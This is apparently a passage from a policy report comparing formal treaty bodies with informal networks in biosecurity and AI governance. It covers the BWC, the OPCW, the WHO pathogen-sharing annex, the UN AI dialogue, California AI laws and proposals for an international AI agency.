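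The main technical problem is that violations are rare. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant facilities and five of them hide weapons work. A system that flags 80% of the guilty sites and 1% of the innocent ones would produce four correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Each false alarm would be an accusation against a government, which would have every reason to dispute it. Inspectors would then have to visit the flagged sites, and the BWC has no inspectors. AI could make inspectors more efficient, but it is a poor replacement for them.

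Trust is the other difficulty. A government that fears American espionage would be unlikely to share its laboratories' data with a system that the United States controls, and it could not rule out that someone had adjusted the system to spare American allies. States could reduce this fear by jointly choosing the data, letting all parties inspect the method and testing it on sites whose status they already know.

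The proposal has had a mixed reception. In *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues (2025) counted Trump's pledge among the signs of momentum around the treaty. But CBW Events, which followed the August 2026 session day by day, reports no negotiation over the American initiative. Delegates were still arguing about older questions. India suggested that any verification arrangement should apply equally to all parties, which would be hard to reconcile with a system owned by one government. The United States questioned the words "legally binding". The American offer will not persuade states that have waited since 2001 for Washington to return to binding talks if the United States still resists an obligation to use the system.

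### The chemical weapons comparison

Unlike the biological treaty, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation to implement it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS, the convention has 193 parties, which met on 23–27 November 2026 with the next year's budget on the agenda.

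| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 190 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | About 4 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | Around $2 million | More than €80 million |
| Routine inspections | None | 241 at industrial sites in a typical year before COVID-19 |
| Decisions on substance | Consensus | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote |
| Scientific advice | Mechanism still under negotiation | A board of 25 experts serving in a personal capacity |

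Inspectors confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. American chemical manufacturers helped make this possible by taking part in trial inspections and supporting the treaty, because they wanted to protect their reputation and avoid trade restrictions. Drug companies were much more hostile to routine visits under the biological protocol.

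How a body makes decisions (the second-to-last row of the table) may matter as much as its funding. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let its investigators name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 they voted to suspend some of Syria's rights. If the OPCW had required consensus, a single member could have blocked either decision. Formal bodies can work without consensus, but states that already hold a veto seldom agree to give it up.

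Inspections have limits too. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators found that its forces used chemical weapons afterwards. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none has, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and might invite retaliation.

A biological counterpart to the OPCW would not produce the same results. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material that inspectors can count, while a few living cells can grow into a dangerous quantity within days. Inspectors of biological sites would have to judge what people intend and how their projects fit together. An office much larger than four people could still check declarations and investigate suspicious outbreaks.

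### Samples in exchange for vaccines

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it has not taken effect. They postponed its hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under the proposed annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would receive some of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them.

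The bargain responds to a dispute over access to vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu virus to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. States settled that dispute in 2011 with an arrangement for influenza. During COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, so the same grievance returned on a larger scale.

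*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article critical of the agreement from the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News, quotes the main terms. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production, donating at least half of that share and reserving the rest for WHO at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would set aside about 20 million for WHO and donate at least 10 million of them.

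A country can publish a genetic sequence in a day, and anyone can copy it for free. The vaccines offered in exchange arrive months later, if at all, when every government wants them for its own people. Countries that supply samples therefore want manufacturers to sign binding contracts first, while companies and their home governments do not want paperwork to delay the research. Both concerns are sound, which is why WHO describes the two sides of the system as "on equal footing".

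Negotiators missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement annex in May 2026. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that all member states backed more time. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that negotiators at the eighth round in September were still discussing which pathogens count, what laboratories and sequence databases must do, and whom an advisory group would report to.

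The ninth round ran from 2 to 13 November. The African Group proposed that states or regional hubs keep control of the materials and data. A manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or hub for access and another with WHO for sharing the benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. This would give suppliers more leverage, but a company that needed dozens of access agreements in an emergency might lose weeks. A single standard contract, agreed beforehand, would keep most of the leverage with much less delay.

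The round ended without a final text, though the co-chairs reported significant progress on both access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says that states reaffirmed they would finish by May 2027. They have scheduled three more rounds, for January, February and March.

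No country can sign the agreement until member states adopt the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to PAHO's *Member States approve WHO Pandemic Agreement in World Health Assembly Committee*. Negotiators saved the rest of the text by postponing the annex in 2025, and the delay in signing kept poorer countries from having to accept new duties before they knew the benefits. But it also leaves even the uncontroversial parts without legal force. Because the United States has left WHO, the system may also lack the home government of some of the largest vaccine makers, though individual companies could still sign contracts.

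### The UN Global Dialogue on AI

AI has no treaty body comparable to either of these. The UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution that set up its scientific panel. United Nations (2026) describes it as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI and cannot impose rules.

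The argument for the Dialogue is that it is open to more states. Natorski notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI. The Dialogue invites all 193 UN members, including many that will never build a frontier model but will be affected by them.

The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia gave higher figures on the opening day, with more than 4,000 people and 170 countries.

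Before the meeting, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building up countries' own capacity first, while most others put safety first. Governments may take the dangers seriously and still choose this order, because a country without data centres or trained engineers may fear depending entirely on foreign companies more urgently. A safety proposal that includes training and equipment therefore has a better chance of wide support than one that only restricts.

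The co-chairs published a summary, which is much easier to produce than a negotiated declaration because states don't have to approve each sentence. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two were that AI holds promise if states weigh its benefits against its risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist. Few governments would dispute either. The summary records what many participants already think and doesn't commit any of them to testing models or reporting accidents.

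Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She also told reporters that governments and companies should protect children now instead of waiting for a global framework. The second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, could produce something more useful by asking each government to name a contact for AI incidents. Governments could do this without agreeing on a common text, and outsiders could easily check whether they had done it.

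### A seat without a vote

In all these bodies states make the decisions, but scientists, companies and civil society groups can affect what reaches the table.

| | Scientists | Companies | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Brief delegates and advise governments | Work mainly through governments and side events | Attend open meetings and publish reports |
| OPCW | Advise through its scientific board | Declare chemicals and admit inspectors | Attend the yearly conference if accredited |
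| Pandemic Agreement talks | Advise on samples and sequence data | Comment now, and would sign contracts later | Comment on proposals and lobby delegates |
| UN Global Dialogue | Present the UN panel's findings | Speak and send submissions | Speak and send submissions |

Expertise gives outsiders some influence. During the August session, UNIDIR and the BWC support unit held two meetings with outside experts, one on the design of the scientific advice mechanism and one where researchers presented practical tools, some still under development, including IBBIS's open-source DNA screening program. Diplomats change posts every few years, and by February 2026 few of those in the room had gone through the briefings on scientific advice that preceded the 2022 conference, so outside groups often remember more of the history than the delegations do. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is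 Working to Keep Up* argues that outside groups can also provide training and analysis for countries with few staff. A group that does this gains influence over those countries' positions, so it should disclose who pays for its work.

Companies have a different kind of power because some agreements cannot work without them. The WHO bargain fails if vaccine makers refuse the contracts, whatever governments have signed. In the October talks, negotiators planned a separate session with laboratories, which would have to handle the samples. Such consultations are sensible as long as patients' groups and health workers from poorer countries are consulted too.

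Access can also be unequal. After the Global Dialogue, the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission on AI with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Stokel-Walker reports that it had no representatives from civil society or academia, and that an open letter protested their absence. The commission has no regulatory power, but it can influence which projects attract money and attention.

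The dispute over who may attend has done more damage at the BWC. Russia objects to the terms on which observers take part in the annual meeting of states, so the parties have been unable to adopt the meeting's rules of procedure. Since 2022 they have been able to do little more than set the next year's dates, and have not properly discussed the budget or the support unit's annual report.

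## Informal networks and formal bodies compared

The Australia Group has revised its export lists for four decades without a treaty, while the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have been unable since 2022 to adopt rules of procedure for their annual meeting. This comparison is not a fair test of the two forms, because the Group's members agreed from the start on what they wanted to control, whereas the convention's parties include countries that object to those controls. Three theories address which tasks suit which form.

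### Hard and soft law

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal judge how "hard" a law is by whether it binds, how precise it is, and whether it gives an outside body such as a court the authority to interpret and apply it. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) adopt this definition in *Hard vs. Soft Law* and treat hardness as a matter of degree. By this measure, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is binding but otherwise rather soft, because its ban depends on a state's purpose and no independent body decides whether a state has broken it.

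Abbott and Snidal expect governments to choose hard law when cooperation is valuable and cheating is tempting. Hard law is difficult to revise, and it takes longer to negotiate because each side fights over words that will bind it. Soft law is better suited to problems that nobody yet understands well, since the parties can change it as they learn. It also leaves a government more freedom of action.

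Hard law deters cheating by increasing the harm a violator can expect to suffer. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman (2003) lists three ways to do this: making the agreement a formal treaty, requiring the parties to settle disputes through a set procedure, and monitoring what they do. But a damaged reputation hurts the violator without compensating anyone, so increasing the expected harm is not always better for the parties as a whole.

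Suppose that breaking a biosecurity agreement does 100 units of harm to the other parties. Under a pledge, the chance of a breach is 30% and a violator loses 10 units of reputation, so the expected loss to all parties, including the violator, is 33 (0.3 × 110). Under a treaty, a violator loses 80 units. If the treaty cuts the chance of a breach only to 20%, the expected loss rises to 36 (0.2 × 180). The treaty reduces the expected loss only if it brings the chance of a breach below about 18%, which it may not do if nobody is likely to detect one.

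### Informal organisations and orchestration

In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2011) focus more on the organisation than on the text of agreements. They expect informal networks of states to act faster in a crisis than formal bodies because members can exchange information without going through a bureaucracy. Members can also decide who sees that information, and can revise or ignore a plan when circumstances change.

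An informal group can pool information and help members agree on a common rule, but it is poorly equipped to enforce that rule by monitoring members and punishing cheating. Such groups attract members partly because joining demands little. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to intercept shipments related to weapons of mass destruction, has no secretariat and lets members decide case by case whether to take part in an exercise, and its membership has grown sevenfold.

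In orchestration, a formal body with little power works through private groups or other organisations that already share its aims. It offers them information, money or endorsement, and they try to influence the companies or scientists it cannot command. This should be quick if capable partners already exist. It also suits uncertain problems, because the formal body can support several partners and compare their results. Governments give up little freedom, but secrecy is harder with more parties involved, and the formal body's main sanction is to withdraw its support. The World Health Organization did something similar on a small scale when it referred to the Tianjin guidelines, which universities and academies had written for scientists.

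Frontier AI is a hard case for all three theories. Experts disagree about where the danger begins, which favours soft rules that are easy to revise. But companies can earn a lot by skimping on safety, which favours hard rules with inspection. These needs conflict only if a single text has to meet both. The work can be divided, as in DNA screening, by putting the duty in law and leaving the technical details to a more flexible group.

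*Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) offers a rival explanation for why states choose informal bodies. A government may prefer an informal body because it could not get a formal one approved at home, or because its negotiators want more independence. If states disagree about the form, the more powerful ones may impose their choice. An informal body may therefore exist because a powerful member refused anything stronger, even if the task needed a treaty.

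### What the counts of organisations show

Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, identified 149 informal organisations of states founded since 1815. Security was the main subject of 32% of them, compared with 4% of formal organisations. This difference contradicts the older expectation that states want binding agreements when the stakes are highest, and supports the idea that they guard their secrets and freedom of action most closely then.

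The informal organisations also lasted surprisingly well. Only 19 of the 149 (13%) had ended without a replacement by 2017, while 178 of 528 formal organisations (34%) had ended by 2015. Vabulas and Snidal warn that the informal ones are younger, and age alone could account for the gap. If every organisation had a 0.7% chance of ending each year, about 13% would have ended after 19 years and 34% after 60. Short-lived informal groups are also less likely to leave records, so some are probably missing from the count. The figures are poor evidence that informality makes organisations last longer, but they do show that groups without a treaty don't usually disband soon after forming.

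Researchers disagree about whether informal organisations are smaller than formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal found that informal organisations average 24 members and formal ones 37. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* reports that the two kinds are similar in size and that informal ones make up a third of all operating international organisations. That study counts any organisation with a non-binding founding text as informal, whereas Vabulas and Snidal exclude those with a secretariat. Large groups are hard to run without staff, so the narrower definition probably excludes many of the bigger informal organisations.

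Access is unequal under either definition if small states join few groups. In the 2020 count, each G8 member belonged to 47 to 59 informal organisations, while some small African, Caribbean and Pacific states belonged to five to ten.

### The two forms side by side

The theories do better on some features than on others when applied to AI and biosecurity.

| | Informal networks should | Formal bodies should | A case that fits | A case that contradicts the theory |
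|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Act quickly | Act slowly | AI institutes ran a joint test around the time they founded their network | The UN's AI panel reported within five months of its appointment, but six AI companies took 20 months to agree on sharing warnings |
| Membership | Stay small and like-minded | Include nearly everyone | The Australia Group has 42 member countries and the BWC has 190 parties | More than 100 countries have volunteered for outside reviews of their health defences |
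| Confidentiality | Keep secrets easily | Disclose more | The Frontier Model Forum keeps its members' warnings private | Chemical weapons inspectors let factories hide trade secrets |
| Legitimacy | Satisfy mainly their members | Give every state a say | Countries outside the Australia Group complain about its controls | The United States voted against the UN panel's members |
| Verification | Rely on trust | Send inspectors | The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors | The BWC has none, while voluntary health reviews send in foreign experts |
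| Penalties | Rely on embarrassment | Impose sanctions | The EU can fine AI companies | The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country but contain no penalties |
| Survival after a change of government | Depend on each new leader | Outlast leaders | The BWC has been in force since 1975 | The Australia Group has met since 1985, while the United States has left the World Health Organization |

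A treaty can give inspectors a legal right to enter, but the parties must write that right into the text and pay for the staff. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did neither. In the voluntary health reviews, governments chose to invite the inspectors, which works as long as the governments that matter most have nothing to hide.

In the two exceptions, speed depended more on how many people could block a decision than on legal form. The UN panel was fast because its members controlled the text and governments could not edit it. The companies were slow because their lawyers had to settle the terms first.

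### What evaluations in other fields found

Multi-stakeholder initiatives have a longer record in fields such as forestry and palm oil, where companies and civil society groups jointly set standards for producers. MSI Integrity, which researches these initiatives, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose* in 2020 after about a decade of work. It examined 40 international standard-setting initiatives and concluded that they did not effectively hold companies to account, protect people from abuse or give victims a remedy. Only about 13% had affected people on their governing bodies. MSI Integrity still considered the initiatives useful for learning and building trust.

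The study mostly assessed how the initiatives were designed and what evidence of results existed. Few initiatives had measured their effect on the people they were supposed to protect, so the study is stronger evidence of poor accountability than of no benefit. It also covered human rights, where the victims are often poor workers and the companies are their employers or buyers. One difference with safety is that executives and their families would also suffer in a pandemic.

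Philipp Pattberg and Oscar Widerberg reviewed a different group in *Transnational Multistakeholder Partnerships for Sustainable Development* (2016), using a database of more than 300 partnerships registered with the United Nations after its 2002 summit in Johannesburg. About 38% showed no activity or no measurable output, and another 26% were doing things not directly related to their stated goals. That leaves about 36% visibly doing what they had promised.

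Registration was easy and involved little checking, which may explain much of the failure. Pattberg and Widerberg associated success with capable leaders, suitable partners, precise goals, secure funding, professional management and regular monitoring. They also pointed to conditions outside a partnership's control, such as the nature of the problem. The lesson for AI is to judge partnerships by their results rather than by how many organisations sign up. If a partnership announces an evaluation repository, for example, outsiders can easily check a year later whether it contains any evaluations.

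One private agreement did much better on accountability. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, global unions and clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair. Independent engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and published their findings. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and in 2018 one brand agreed to a $2.3 million settlement.

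That agreement does not fit neatly into the theories, because it was private but legally binding. It also depended on unusual conditions. The disaster had embarrassed the brands, unions could speak for the workers, and engineers already knew what a safe building looked like. AI developers have no equivalent of a building code, and most people a dangerous model could harm have no organisation to represent them.

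### How companies gain control, and what might prevent it

Companies can capture an initiative without bribing anyone, because they often pay for its staff, understand the technology better than anyone else and can threaten to leave. If ten companies each pay a tenth of the budget and three would leave over a strict rule, the staff would lose 30% of their funding if they did their job well and adopted it.

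Unequal resources can have a similar effect without any threat, because small groups struggle to keep up with the drafting, as in the EU process. Some affected people are left out entirely, as laboratory technicians were at the time of Asilomar. People who might be harmed by an engineered outbreak in ten years cannot easily appoint a delegate, so organisers tend to invite professional advocates instead.

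Defenders reply that critics compare these initiatives with good regulation, when the realistic alternative is often no rule at all. This argument is persuasive where governments are absent or incapable. It is much weaker in the United States or Europe, where legislators could act but may choose not to because an initiative already exists. Defenders also point out that companies have information regulators need, and may follow a standard more willingly if they helped to write it. That is a reason to consult companies, but it doesn't require giving them a veto.

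Paying groups to participate would reduce the inequality, but a consumer group that depends on a developer's grants may hesitate to criticise it. California's utilities regulator can instead order a utility to cover the reasonable costs of a consumer group that makes a substantial contribution to a decision, so the utility doesn't choose which groups are funded. Groups must still cover their own costs until the decision, which excludes the poorest. An AI standards body could solve this by advancing money from a common fund to which every large developer must contribute.

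Voting rules can help too. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber holds a third of the votes, however many organisations belong to it, and splits them equally between richer and poorer countries. Companies therefore cannot gain votes by enrolling more companies. They can still recruit friendly civil society groups, so the Council has to check who funds its members.

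Requiring a drafting group to publish objections and its reasons for rejecting them adds almost no work, and it lets outsiders see whether the same interest keeps winning. An independent chair can also resist pressure from the largest participants, as long as they do not choose the chair. Mengesha would rotate the members of the independent panel behind his proposed registry, which gives companies less time to build close relationships with the people judging their plans. But rotation removes members just as they have learned the subject, and few people outside the companies have expertise in frontier AI.

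### How a voluntary practice becomes a duty

Voluntary rules often become binding through national or state law, without any treaty. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, previously a voluntary practice, and to follow it. The law also requires developers to report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must explain how they use external evaluators, but the law does not require an outside audit.

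SB 53 legally requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, but the company still writes most of them. It can lower the risk of a violation by promising less, as long as it publishes and explains the change. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, where acting on a danger sign would cost a company $100 million, a fine of $1 million would be only 1% of that cost, even if the company were certain to be fined. The law's main effect may be to make departures from a framework public.

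Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another California bill, SB 813, in 2025. In that version, the attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some legal protection if sued for injury or damage. This resembles orchestration, because the state would influence developers through private bodies it had approved.

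The design could attract expertise that the state could not hire, and the attorney general could withdraw approval from a careless certifier. But developers would pay certifiers and could choose among them, so each certifier would have a commercial reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. To keep certificates reliable, a state could choose each developer's certifier.

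AB 1405, also from 2025, dealt with auditors. As drafted that year, it would have required a state agency to open a register by 1 January 2027, and auditors to enrol before carrying out audits required by state law. The public could have reported misconduct through the same agency. The bill did not newly require developers to undergo audits, so its effect would have depended on other laws that did. It would still have been useful groundwork, because requiring developers to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one.

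### Preparing for law or replacing it

Informal organisations of states rarely become formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal found that 36 of their 149 cases had become more formal, mostly by adding a secretariat. Only 15 of the 149 had adopted a treaty. Those that gained both a treaty and a secretariat took more than 20 years on average to do so. They knew of no formal organisation that had become informal.

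These counts leave out the route through domestic law, which can be much faster. California began requiring AI companies to publish safety frameworks about 20 months after companies promised to do so in Seoul. DNA screening has taken far longer. Suppliers agreed on a screening code in 2009, but by the end of 2026 the United States still had no law covering the whole market.

Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft law tends to prepare for hard law when powerful states agree on the aim. If they disagree about who should gain or lose, each may promote a rival set of rules in the forum that suits it best. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. World Trade Organization rules gave legal weight to voluntary food standards from another body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission. Losing an argument over those standards could then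 mean losing a trade case later, so governments fought harder over them and the Codex process lost much of its flexibility.

The same could happen to AI testing. Government institutes can discuss methods fairly openly as long as their guide isn't binding. If a country made passing those tests a condition of sale, developers and their governments would have a strong reason to influence the details. This doesn't rule out such a law, but the institutes would do well to settle the basic science before one passes and publish their reasons, so that later changes are easier to judge.

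An informal arrangement can also give governments a reason to refuse a formal one. In 2001 the United States rejected the inspection protocol for biological weapons partly because it feared that the protocol would weaken the export controls it coordinated through the Australia Group. It had less to lose by rejecting the protocol because it already had a tool it trusted.

The danger that a voluntary scheme will displace a useful law is greatest when people overestimate what the scheme achieves. Suppose a law would prevent 30 units of harm and take 10 units of political effort to pass. If legislators think an existing pledge already prevents 22 units, the law seems to add only 8, which is less than the effort required, so they drop it. If the pledge actually prevents only 5, the law would have added 25, and legislators made the mistake because nobody had measured the pledge. A voluntary scheme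 is therefore more likely to prepare for law if it has an expiry date and outside checks on its results. The EU's code had a stronger safeguard, because the Commission could impose its own rules if the drafters failed.

Mengesha takes a more favourable view of voluntary arrangements and suggests that transparency alone may greatly improve coordination. This is plausible when companies want the same outcome and only need to know one another's plans, but less so when a company gains by breaking its promise, because rivals who see the breach may copy it.

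### An inspectorate modelled on nuclear energy

Natorski cites a survey of 47 proposals for new AI institutions, whose proposed functions include building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and sharing benefits. The UN panel already does some of the scientific work and the network of testing institutes helps with standards, but no international body enforces limits on AI.

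The best-known model for a formal body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has promoted peaceful nuclear technology and checked that states do not divert it to weapons since 1957. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a similar International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of AI and monitor safeguards. The agency would grow in stages.

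1. Government institutes run the first tests of frontier models.
2. They develop their international network.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency starts to monitor whether countries apply them.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The incentive would be access to advanced chips, which countries could import under a separate agreement only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Belfield argues that this is practical because training a frontier model needs enormous, visible data centres and few companies make the essential equipment. The dual-use goods on the nuclear control lists each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors could monitor the chips by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen ones. A chip that did not answer in time might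 be in use for an undeclared training run. Inspectors would learn nothing about the content of the work.

The plan assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would lose much of its appeal if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less, or to spread training over many sites. Like the EU's code, it does little about biological design tools. It also covers training better than copying, because a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't detect the theft by finding something missing, as nuclear inspectors can when they weigh uranium.

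The nuclear precedent also gives less reason than its supporters suggest to think that an AI agency could constrain powerful countries. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their nuclear material, while the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. An AI agency would need to make inspections mandatory for the United States and China, where the most important developers are. Withholding chips would put little pressure on the United States, which designs them, and China already faces export controls and is developing its own chips.

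Formal bodies also take a long time to build and strengthen. The IAEA began work 12 years after the first nuclear weapons, and its inspectors later missed a secret programme in Iraq that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments agreed on wider inspection powers only in 1997. Belfield accepts that building such institutions may take decades, so he proposes gradual steps. But the second step has since run into trouble because of the dispute over Britain's access to new American models.

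China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which the World Internet Conference presents as a contribution to global governance. If the United States and China each support a different institution, developing countries may gain some bargaining power, but neither institution would have inspectors in both of the leading AI countries. Shaffer and Pollack expect rival rules in this situation.

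### Several smaller bodies instead of one agency

The alternative is to divide the work among several bodies. One could assess the science, another could agree on testing methods, and a third could pass on incident reports, each with different member countries. A dispute over one task would not stop work on the others, and governments could close a failing body while keeping the rest. Vabulas and Snidal note that overlapping organisations can reinforce one another and help states get around a deadlock. They can also contradict each other and let states choose whichever forum suits them best.

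In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued that a central body could have more political influence and save countries the cost of attending many meetings, which matters most to poor ones, but could also be slow and hard to reform. They warned that getting locked into a badly designed central body might be worse than having many separate ones. That risk seems serious in 2026, because governments still disagree about whether an AI agency should mainly share technology, test models or stop dangerous ones.

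Whether overlap makes people safer depends on how the bodies' decisions are combined. Suppose three testing bodies each have an independent 70% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model. If the developer needs approval from all three, the model gets through only if all three miss the flaw, so the chance of stopping it is about 97%. If approval from any one of them is enough, all three have to find the flaw to stop the model, and the chance falls to about 34%, which is lower than the 70% chance with a single body.

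Smaller bodies could avoid this by sharing results, so that a developer refused by one could not hide the refusal from the next. Testing institutes could do this without a treaty, much as the Australia Group's members did for refused export licences. They would still need domestic laws to obtain the models and keep unapproved ones off the market.
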